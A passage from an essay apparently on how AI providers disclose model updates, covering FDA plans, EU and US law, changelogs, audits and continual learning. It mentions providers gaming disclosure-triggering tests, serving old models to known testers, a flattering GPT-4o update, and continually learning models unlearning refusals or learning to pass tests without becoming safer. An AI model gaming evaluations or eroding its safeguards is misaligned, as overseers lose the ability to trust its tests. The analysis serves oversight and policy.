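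Caption Guidance is an early example. The software shows medical staff without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to take images of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020 and later drew attention to the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

A hypothetical plan for a device of this kind might let the manufacturer retrain the software on new images and release the new version to hospitals, provided that nurses who use it still get usable pictures in at least 90% of examinations. The manufacturer would have to apply again if it wanted the software to guide lung scans as well, because the plan covers only the heart.

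Under this system, the manufacturer has to ask whether the plan covers a change and, if not, whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It doesn't matter much whether the change is in the weights, a prompt or a default. A company that built a device on a hosted language model would need some control over that model's updates, since it could not assess a change it didn't know about.

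Doctors may not hear about a change that the FDA approved in advance. The FDA can require labeling that helps people use the device safely as it changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. How much a doctor learns about a successful update depends on the plan.

The FDA's approach would be harder to apply to a general chatbot. Caption Guidance has one job, so the manufacturer and the FDA can agree on what a good result is. People use ChatGPT for thousands of tasks, and a plan would protect them only against problems its tests measured. The flattering version of GPT-4o might well have passed, because OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

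### Contracts and consumer law

A contract can require notice where AI laws do not. OpenAI and Anthropic promise notice mainly when they retire a model, so a business that also wants notice of changes to filters or defaults would have to negotiate for it. A large bank can probably do that more easily than a small online shop.

EU law will require some of these negotiations. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of a job-screening program and the supplier of its language model will need a written agreement. The European Parliament and Council require this agreement to specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provision does not explicitly mention notice of updates, but the provider could hardly keep its assessment current if the supplier replaced the model without telling it, so the provider has a strong argument for a notice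 clause.

Article 19 of the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services already protects consumers more directly. A company that changes an ongoing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised must have a valid reason that the contract allows, inform the consumer clearly, and charge nothing extra. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice and let the consumer cancel free of charge within 30 days. This right to cancel does not apply if the consumer can keep the old version at no extra cost. The directive's wording is broad enough to cover a subscription to a language model, though it was not written with language models in mind.

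The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by leaving out something important. Under that standard, a provider takes a bigger legal risk by falsely telling customers that nothing has changed than by making a small change without mentioning it.

The US government has also tried to get notice of changes as a customer. In its April 2025 guidance on buying AI (memorandum M-25-22), the White House's Office of Management and Budget included contract terms requiring vendors to notify agencies before adding new AI features or components. Such a term would probably cover a new model, but a vendor could argue that it does not cover a lower default setting, since that would add nothing to the product.

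### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A major court case in 2026 concerned a supplier's power to change its model. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled in a parallel case that another designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

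The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company made this request on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Both decisions can stand for now because they concern different designations under different laws.

The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 gives the government's concern some basis. But every company that hosts its own model can influence it, so if that ability alone were enough, the government's argument would apply equally to OpenAI and Google. The risk is much smaller if an agency runs a fixed copy of the weights on its own machines.

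A designation is also a very blunt way to deal with the risk. It identifies which supplier the military should avoid but provides no notice when any other supplier changes a model.

### One small change under each set of rules

Suppose a provider lowers a live model's default reasoning effort without telling anyone. On a test of 1,000 tasks, correct answers fall from 900 to 873, a loss of 3%. Anthropic measured a drop of the same size from Claude Code's length limit.

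| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Reassess the system if the change was unplanned and affects compliance; correct the instructions if they are now wrong |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Update the documentation if the change makes it inaccurate |
| EU consumer law | In force | Inform consumers; give advance notice and a right to cancel if the harm is more than minor |
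| California's SB 53 | In force | Probably nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Probably nothing, unless the change causes a critical safety incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Applies from January 2027; audits from 2028 | Probably nothing until an audit, and perhaps nothing then |
| FDA rules | In force for medical devices | Follow the approved plan, or seek a new authorization if safety or effectiveness could suffer significantly |
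| Contract | Depends on the customer | Give whatever notice the contract requires |

Whether the job-screening program still complies with the Act could depend on which applicants the 27 extra mistakes affect. If the mistakes are spread evenly among the applicants, the provider could reasonably conclude that the program complies. If all 27 affect a group of 100 older applicants, accuracy for that group might fall from 90% to 63%, which would be much harder to reconcile with the Act even though the overall loss is still 3%.

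The documents for a general-purpose model might not need to change. If the provider measured its published results at high effort, those results are still correct for high effort, even though they no longer describe what customers get by default.

A consumer in the EU would be entitled to clear information about the change, but might not have a right to cancel. The provider could argue that a loss of 3% is minor, or that subscribers can restore the old setting at no extra cost, as Claude Code's users could in March 2026. A company that buys the same model for its employees is not a consumer, so it would have to rely on its contract.

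## What should providers disclose, to whom and when?

Few customers can negotiate a contract that requires notice, so the provider usually decides which changes to announce. Researchers and engineers have proposed several rules for that decision, some based on the measured effects of a change and others on what the provider altered.

### A threshold for telling users

Ferrario and Hatherley want providers to announce an update when its measured effects pass a threshold chosen in advance. The provider first writes a "trustworthiness profile", which lists the qualities the system needs for its job, such as accuracy, and a way to measure each. The provider then divides the possible results into a few trustworthiness levels. Their simplest example measures only accuracy and has three levels, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. If an update lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.92, the system stays in the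 top level. If accuracy falls to 0.89, the system drops a level, and the provider may have to withdraw the update or reassess the system.

Users may also need to know about changes within a level. For these, Ferrario and Hatherley propose a separate rule:

$$\text{If } \Delta\big(m(t_0),\,m(t_i)\big)>\varepsilon,\ \text{disclose the update.}$$

Here *m*(*t*₀) is the set of measurements at deployment, *m*(*tᵢ*) is the set after an update, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. A simple way to calculate the distance is to add up the differences.

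Their main example is a system that helps emergency doctors with suspected strokes. It recommends treating the patient on site, transferring the patient to a specialist centre, or waiting and checking again. After eight months, new firmware on the hospital's scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley don't give figures, but the calculation might look like this:

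| Measurement | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Rate of false alarms | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The total is 0.14, so with a threshold of 0.10 the provider would have to disclose the update. Without the last row, the total would be 0.02, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore works only if someone has thought to measure recommendations by age.

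Ferrario and Hatherley want different notices for different roles. Doctors would see a short banner on the triage screen, warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 "may differ from previous behaviour", with a link to a brief comparison. The hospital's risk managers would get a structured summary, and auditors a full record with test results.

The hospital would also have to acknowledge the notice. Suppose that four days after an update, a junior doctor who hasn't heard about it follows the system's advice and doesn't transfer a patient, who then deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. An acknowledged notice would settle whether the doctor knew, and if the provider had judged the update too small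 to announce, investigators could review that judgment. But a hospital might also use the acknowledgment to blame a doctor who tapped a banner without having time to read it.

The formula can also fail to require notice of a large change, because it always compares the system with its state at deployment. If the next update brings the transfer rate for patients over 75 from 0.42 back to 0.31, the rule doesn't require a notice because the system is close to where it started, even though doctors who had adjusted to 0.42 face another large change. Comparing each update with the last version that users were told about would fix this.

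### Rules based on the kind of change

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes sorting updates by type. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would need a comprehensive risk assessment, while minor performance improvements could get a simpler one or none. Regulators would encourage safety improvements, and providers would publish standard documentation for every change.

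Providers classify an update before they know everything it does, so they may misclassify it. The article uses the flattering version of GPT-4o as a warning, but OpenAI expected that update to be subtle and could easily have called it a minor improvement.

Abraham and Bucknall propose different requirements for three kinds of change. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation. A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as a system prompt, classifier, routing policy or computing budget, would require a log entry within a fixed period, regardless of its measured effect. They leave the thresholds to regulators.

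*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI that US government agencies use to make decisions. Changes that moved outcomes past a preset threshold would normally need extra process, which could include public comment. The paper argues that requiring full legal process for every small adjustment would freeze the use of AI, while requiring none would let agencies avoid public scrutiny.

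### Version numbers, identifiers and overlap

Version numbers in ordinary software often show how significant an update is. Under semantic versioning, going from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 means a bug fix that shouldn't break anything, 1.5.0 means new features, and 2.0.0 means existing programs may stop working. *Model Upgrade as a Breaking Change* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends applying this system to changes in model behaviour. It reports that only about 5% of open pretrained language models on the sharing site Hugging Face use a formal versioning scheme.

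A provider would find it hard to keep the promise behind such a number. Another post on the tianpan.co blog (2026) points out that a developer who breaks compatibility in a patch has introduced a bug and must fix it, but any change to a model's weights or serving software can shift its answers. Compatibility also depends on what a customer asks the model to do, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). When GPT-4 started writing "Yes" instead of "yes" in 2023, the change would have broken programs that looked for the lowercase word but made no difference to most people. No single number could describe both cases, but a provider could publish a compatibility score for each of several kinds of work, such as programming or answers in a fixed format.

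Providers tend to reserve the term "breaking change" for changes that make requests fail. Anthropic lists four for developers moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, one of which is that they can no longer turn off the model's reasoning. It also warns about a change that causes no error: by default, text that the model writes between tool calls now comes back empty, so an app that shows this text as progress updates will stop showing them. The warning is a good example of disclosure because it covers which apps the change affects, what their users will see and how to fix it.

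Another proposal is to attach a version identifier to every response so that customers can sort saved answers by version. OpenAI's system fingerprints were too detailed for this, since a single snapshot produced dozens of them. A better identifier would change only when the provider deliberately altered a component, and it would point to the matching changelog entry. There is some demand for this in finance, where FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of an AI risk framework, warns that model changes without version control or notification can undermine testing.

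Advance notice is more useful if the old version stays available for a while. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting AI tests, would keep supporting the old version of the format for at least 90 days after a breaking change. If a model provider did the same, the online shop could use that time to run both models on the same refund requests. But keeping a large model available costs much more than supporting an old file format. A provider that released an update every 30 days and kept each old version for 90 more would have to run four versions at once, so a 90-day overlap makes most sense for major changes.

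Providers could also notify users whenever a different model answers. Anthropic already labels fallbacks from its Fable models. According to its developer guide, its smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models also name the policy area when a classifier blocks a request.

### What a changelog entry could look like

tianpan.co's *The AI Changelog Problem* (2026) recommends about six fields for a changelog entry, including what changed, why, and how much the behaviour changed. It describes "improved the prompt" as "not an entry, it's an apology".

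Anthropic's entry for the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces, was better than that, but it gave no test results and didn't mention any tasks that might suffer. A fuller version might look like this, with invented test results because Anthropic didn't publish its own:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Claude Code 2.1.68, 4 March 2026 |
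| Layer changed | Default reasoning effort for Opus 4.6, from high to medium |
| Reason | At high effort, the model sometimes reasons for so long that the program seems frozen |
| Results before and after | Coding tasks solved: 370 of 500 before, 361 after. Median wait: 48 seconds before, 21 after |
| Tasks with a different result | 24 now fail that used to pass; 15 now pass that used to fail |
| Known regressions | Tasks that edit five or more files: 62 of 100 solved before, 53 after |
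| Affected users | Max and Team subscribers on the default setting |
| Way back | Use /model to select high effort |

A developer who read this could accept the faster setting for small edits and choose high effort for work on many files. Someone who kept the default would at least know where to check more carefully.

The entry should also mention uncertainty. If the new setting were no worse overall, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 15 would still occur about a fifth of the time. The provider could run more tasks to find out whether the setting is worse. A rule that covered only statistically significant losses would discourage this, because a provider could avoid giving notice by running small tests.

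The last field can also show that some users cannot return to the previous version or setting. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported in April that Pro subscribers could not change the default effort in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, another Anthropic product. An entry for those users would have had to include this limitation. The March release also removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from Claude Code for people using Anthropic's own API, and automatically moved those who had pinned either model to Opus 4.6. For them, the entry announced the removal of a version without any overlap.

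### Three real cases

The table shows what each rule would probably have produced in three of the known cases.

| Rule | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude Code effort, March 2026 | Fable 5 hidden limit, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for measured effects | No notice, without a test for flattery | Perhaps no notice, since the measured loss was small | No notice, since few requests were affected |
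| Oversight by type of update | Possibly a light review | A light review or none | Full review of the new model; the limit might count as a safety improvement |
| Semantic version number | A small step, with no warning | A small step | No change after launch |
| Log of changed components | Entry on the first day, without mentioning flattery | Entry on the first day | Entry at launch, but nothing with each answer |
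| Version identifier | New identifier as the update reached each user | New identifier if it covered settings | Same identifier until Anthropic changed the policy |
| Advance notice and overlap | Users could have kept the old version | Users could have prepared, and could keep high effort | No earlier version of Fable 5 to keep |
| Notice when another model answers | None | None | None |

A threshold for measured effects would have failed in the GPT-4o case because OpenAI's tests and its trial with users looked good. The log would have had an entry on 24 April, but OpenAI could only have written what it knew, perhaps that the model now made better use of feedback and memory. Even that would have helped a little, because people who noticed the excessive praise that weekend could have connected it with the update, and researchers would have known their earlier results might be out of date.

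A broader comparison of the model's answers might have detected a difference, since some testers had noticed a change in tone, but it would not have shown whether users would be better or worse off. OpenAI's response relied partly on human judgment. OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good, and planned to let some users try certain updates first in an opt-in "alpha" phase. Those users would know they were using a new version, unlike ordinary users in April.

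Users got notice of the change to Claude Code's reasoning effort on the first day, but Nolan reports that many still complained that Anthropic had not highlighted it. A rule about when to give notice would have changed little in this case, and more specific content in the notice would have helped more.

The other two changes to Claude Code show why providers should record what they alter even when they expect no harm. On 26 March, Anthropic could have logged that Claude Code would now delete old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour. Anthropic didn't know that a bug made the deletion repeat, but the log entry would have given developers a clue to why their sessions were losing context two weeks before the fix. The limit on answer length passed Anthropic's first set of evaluations, so a rule requiring notice only when those evaluations showed a decline would not have applied.

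Almost no disclosure rule would have covered the hidden limit in Fable 5. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so even if it had ruined every affected answer, the overall success rate would have fallen by at most about 0.03 percentage points. The limit was also present from the day of release, so a customer watching for changes would not have seen any. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison quotes a passage specifying that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model, so a rule about switching models would not have applied.

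Critics found the passage in the system card within hours, so public documents can work well when many experts read them. But users could not learn from the card which of their answers were affected. For users to know that, providers would have to notify them whenever a safeguard blocks, reroutes or deliberately weakens an answer, whichever model writes it. Under that rule, the first affected user would have received a notice with the answer.

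A combination of disclosure rules would work better than any single one. Providers could log every deliberate change to a component, use the measured effects of those changes to decide which to show users prominently, and label any answer that a safeguard has altered. The log would still be useful when the provider's tests miss a problem, because it includes changes whether or not the tests detected an effect.

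### Objections

A provider can log every change without interrupting anyone. The shop's developer could subscribe to the log, while the employee who reviews refunds hears only about changes that affect refunds. This would help answer the most common objection, that people would receive too many notices, which is also why Ferrario and Hatherley want a threshold. Prominent notices might also be fairly rare. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, and a notice for each would hardly have overwhelmed users. Changes to prompts and filters are probably much more frequent, so those belong mainly in the log.

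Urgent safety fixes are a stronger objection to advance notice. When OpenAI realized what was wrong with GPT-4o, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday. A compulsory 90-day overlap would have kept the flattering version available until late July. Providers should be able to make such a fix immediately and log it within perhaps three days. Providers could abuse this exception by calling every change urgent, so the log entry should explain why the fix could not wait.

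Some companies may also object that a detailed log would reveal trade secrets. The entry format on tianpan.co includes the exact change to the prompt, which is reasonable for teams in one company but not for a provider whose competitors read its changelog. Users mostly need to know how the behaviour changed. A provider can tell a doctor that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 have changed without revealing anything about the model's weights or training data. An entry might still reveal something embarrassing, such as a cut in computing power per answer, but customers have a good reason to want to know this.

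Notices can also help attackers. Attackers who read in a log that a provider had loosened its filter for cyberattacks would know when to try again. Anthropic argued in the case of Fable 5 that people can probe a safeguard they can see. The provider can reduce this risk by naming only a broad category, and it might delay the details of a specific weakness until it has fixed that weakness everywhere. Notices about individual answers are harder to delay, since they are meant to warn the user not to rely on that answer. Anthropic's current compromise is to give such notices and charge for some refusals to discourage probing.

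The cost is likely to fall hardest on small providers. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist the triggers they propose, partly because of the expense and added exposure to audits. Logging a new prompt takes a few minutes, but running a broad set of tests for every change could be a serious burden for a company with ten employees. Regulators could require the log from everyone and the tests only from large providers. Some useful disclosures take little effort, such as Together AI's note of the precision at which it runs each model.

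### Who should check the disclosures?

If providers write their own logs and choose their own tests, they can omit information and pick easy tests. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies might optimize their models for the tests that trigger disclosure while behaviour those tests don't measure changes. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, though neither would eliminate the problem.

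Ristea and Mavroudis would choose how to check for changes according to how much is at stake. Regulators and auditors need strong evidence because a provider may have a reason to hide a change, so they should use attestation, in which hardware signs a record of what is running. Researchers who want to know whether a model has changed since an earlier study can use outside tests, which don't need the provider's cooperation. The same tests could be used to monitor a model continuously between audits.

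But attestation shows only which version is running, not whether the provider described it fairly. An auditor could check that by picking, say, 50 changes at random from the provider's internal deployment records and looking for each in the public log. If the provider had left out 10% of its changes, the sample would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one omitted change. The auditor could also rerun some of the tests to check the reported results.

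Outside testers also face legal obstacles. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied explicitly restrict benchmarking or have broad rules against competing products that could discourage it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency, prohibits benchmarking in its terms. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 under a rule about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

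Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. They should be able to collect their data before notifying the provider, because a dishonest provider that knew who they were could give their accounts the old version of the model.

### Models that learn in use

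All these proposals assume that an update happens at a particular time. That would not be true under continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as people use it. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. A chatbot's memory feature is different because it stores information about a user without changing the weights. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for frontier models.

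A coding assistant that keeps learning after deployment could pick up a team's conventions and stop repeating mistakes the team has already corrected. But it could also unlearn its safety training. Many people who argue with a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so an assistant that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less. The safeguard would then weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it, and the provider would have no update to announce.

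A log of changed components would be almost useless here, because the weights would change all day. Version numbers would have the same problem. Oxford AIGI asks whether a model becomes a new version after a million conversations or ten million, and there is no natural answer. If a provider saved a copy of the model every night and gave it an identifier, it would have hundreds of versions a year and no obvious way to tell users which ones matter.

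Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, with an automatic new evaluation if it moves further. The choice of baseline would be crucial. Suppose an assistant refuses 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, and the rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. A provider that compares each day with the previous one, using a threshold of one point, will never give notice, even though the assistant will refuse only 77% after 180 days. If the provider compares it with the last version it announced, users will get a notice every 10 or 11 days, each describing a drop of about one point. Only a comparison with the evaluated version would show the full loss of 18 points. Users would therefore need a comparison with the last announced version, to know what has changed since they last adjusted, and auditors would need one with the evaluated version,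 to know whether the safety evaluation still applies.

Testing the model could also change it. If the model learns from the test questions, it may get better at passing tests without becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a saved copy that doesn't learn, but the live model would have changed by the time they finished. Oxford AIGI hopes researchers will eventually be able to check directly whether the parts of a model responsible for refusals are intact, but the tools for tracking those parts through continual learning are not mature.

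Public notices would work even less well if each customer's copy learned separately. Hatherley describes how two copies of the same medical system can come to behave differently because their hospitals supply different data. A changelog for the product would not show what each hospital's copy had learned, so each hospital would need its own log and tests. Returning to an earlier version would also mean losing more than it does now. A team that went back to last month's version of its coding assistant might restore refusals that had disappeared, but would lose everything useful the assistant had learned since then.
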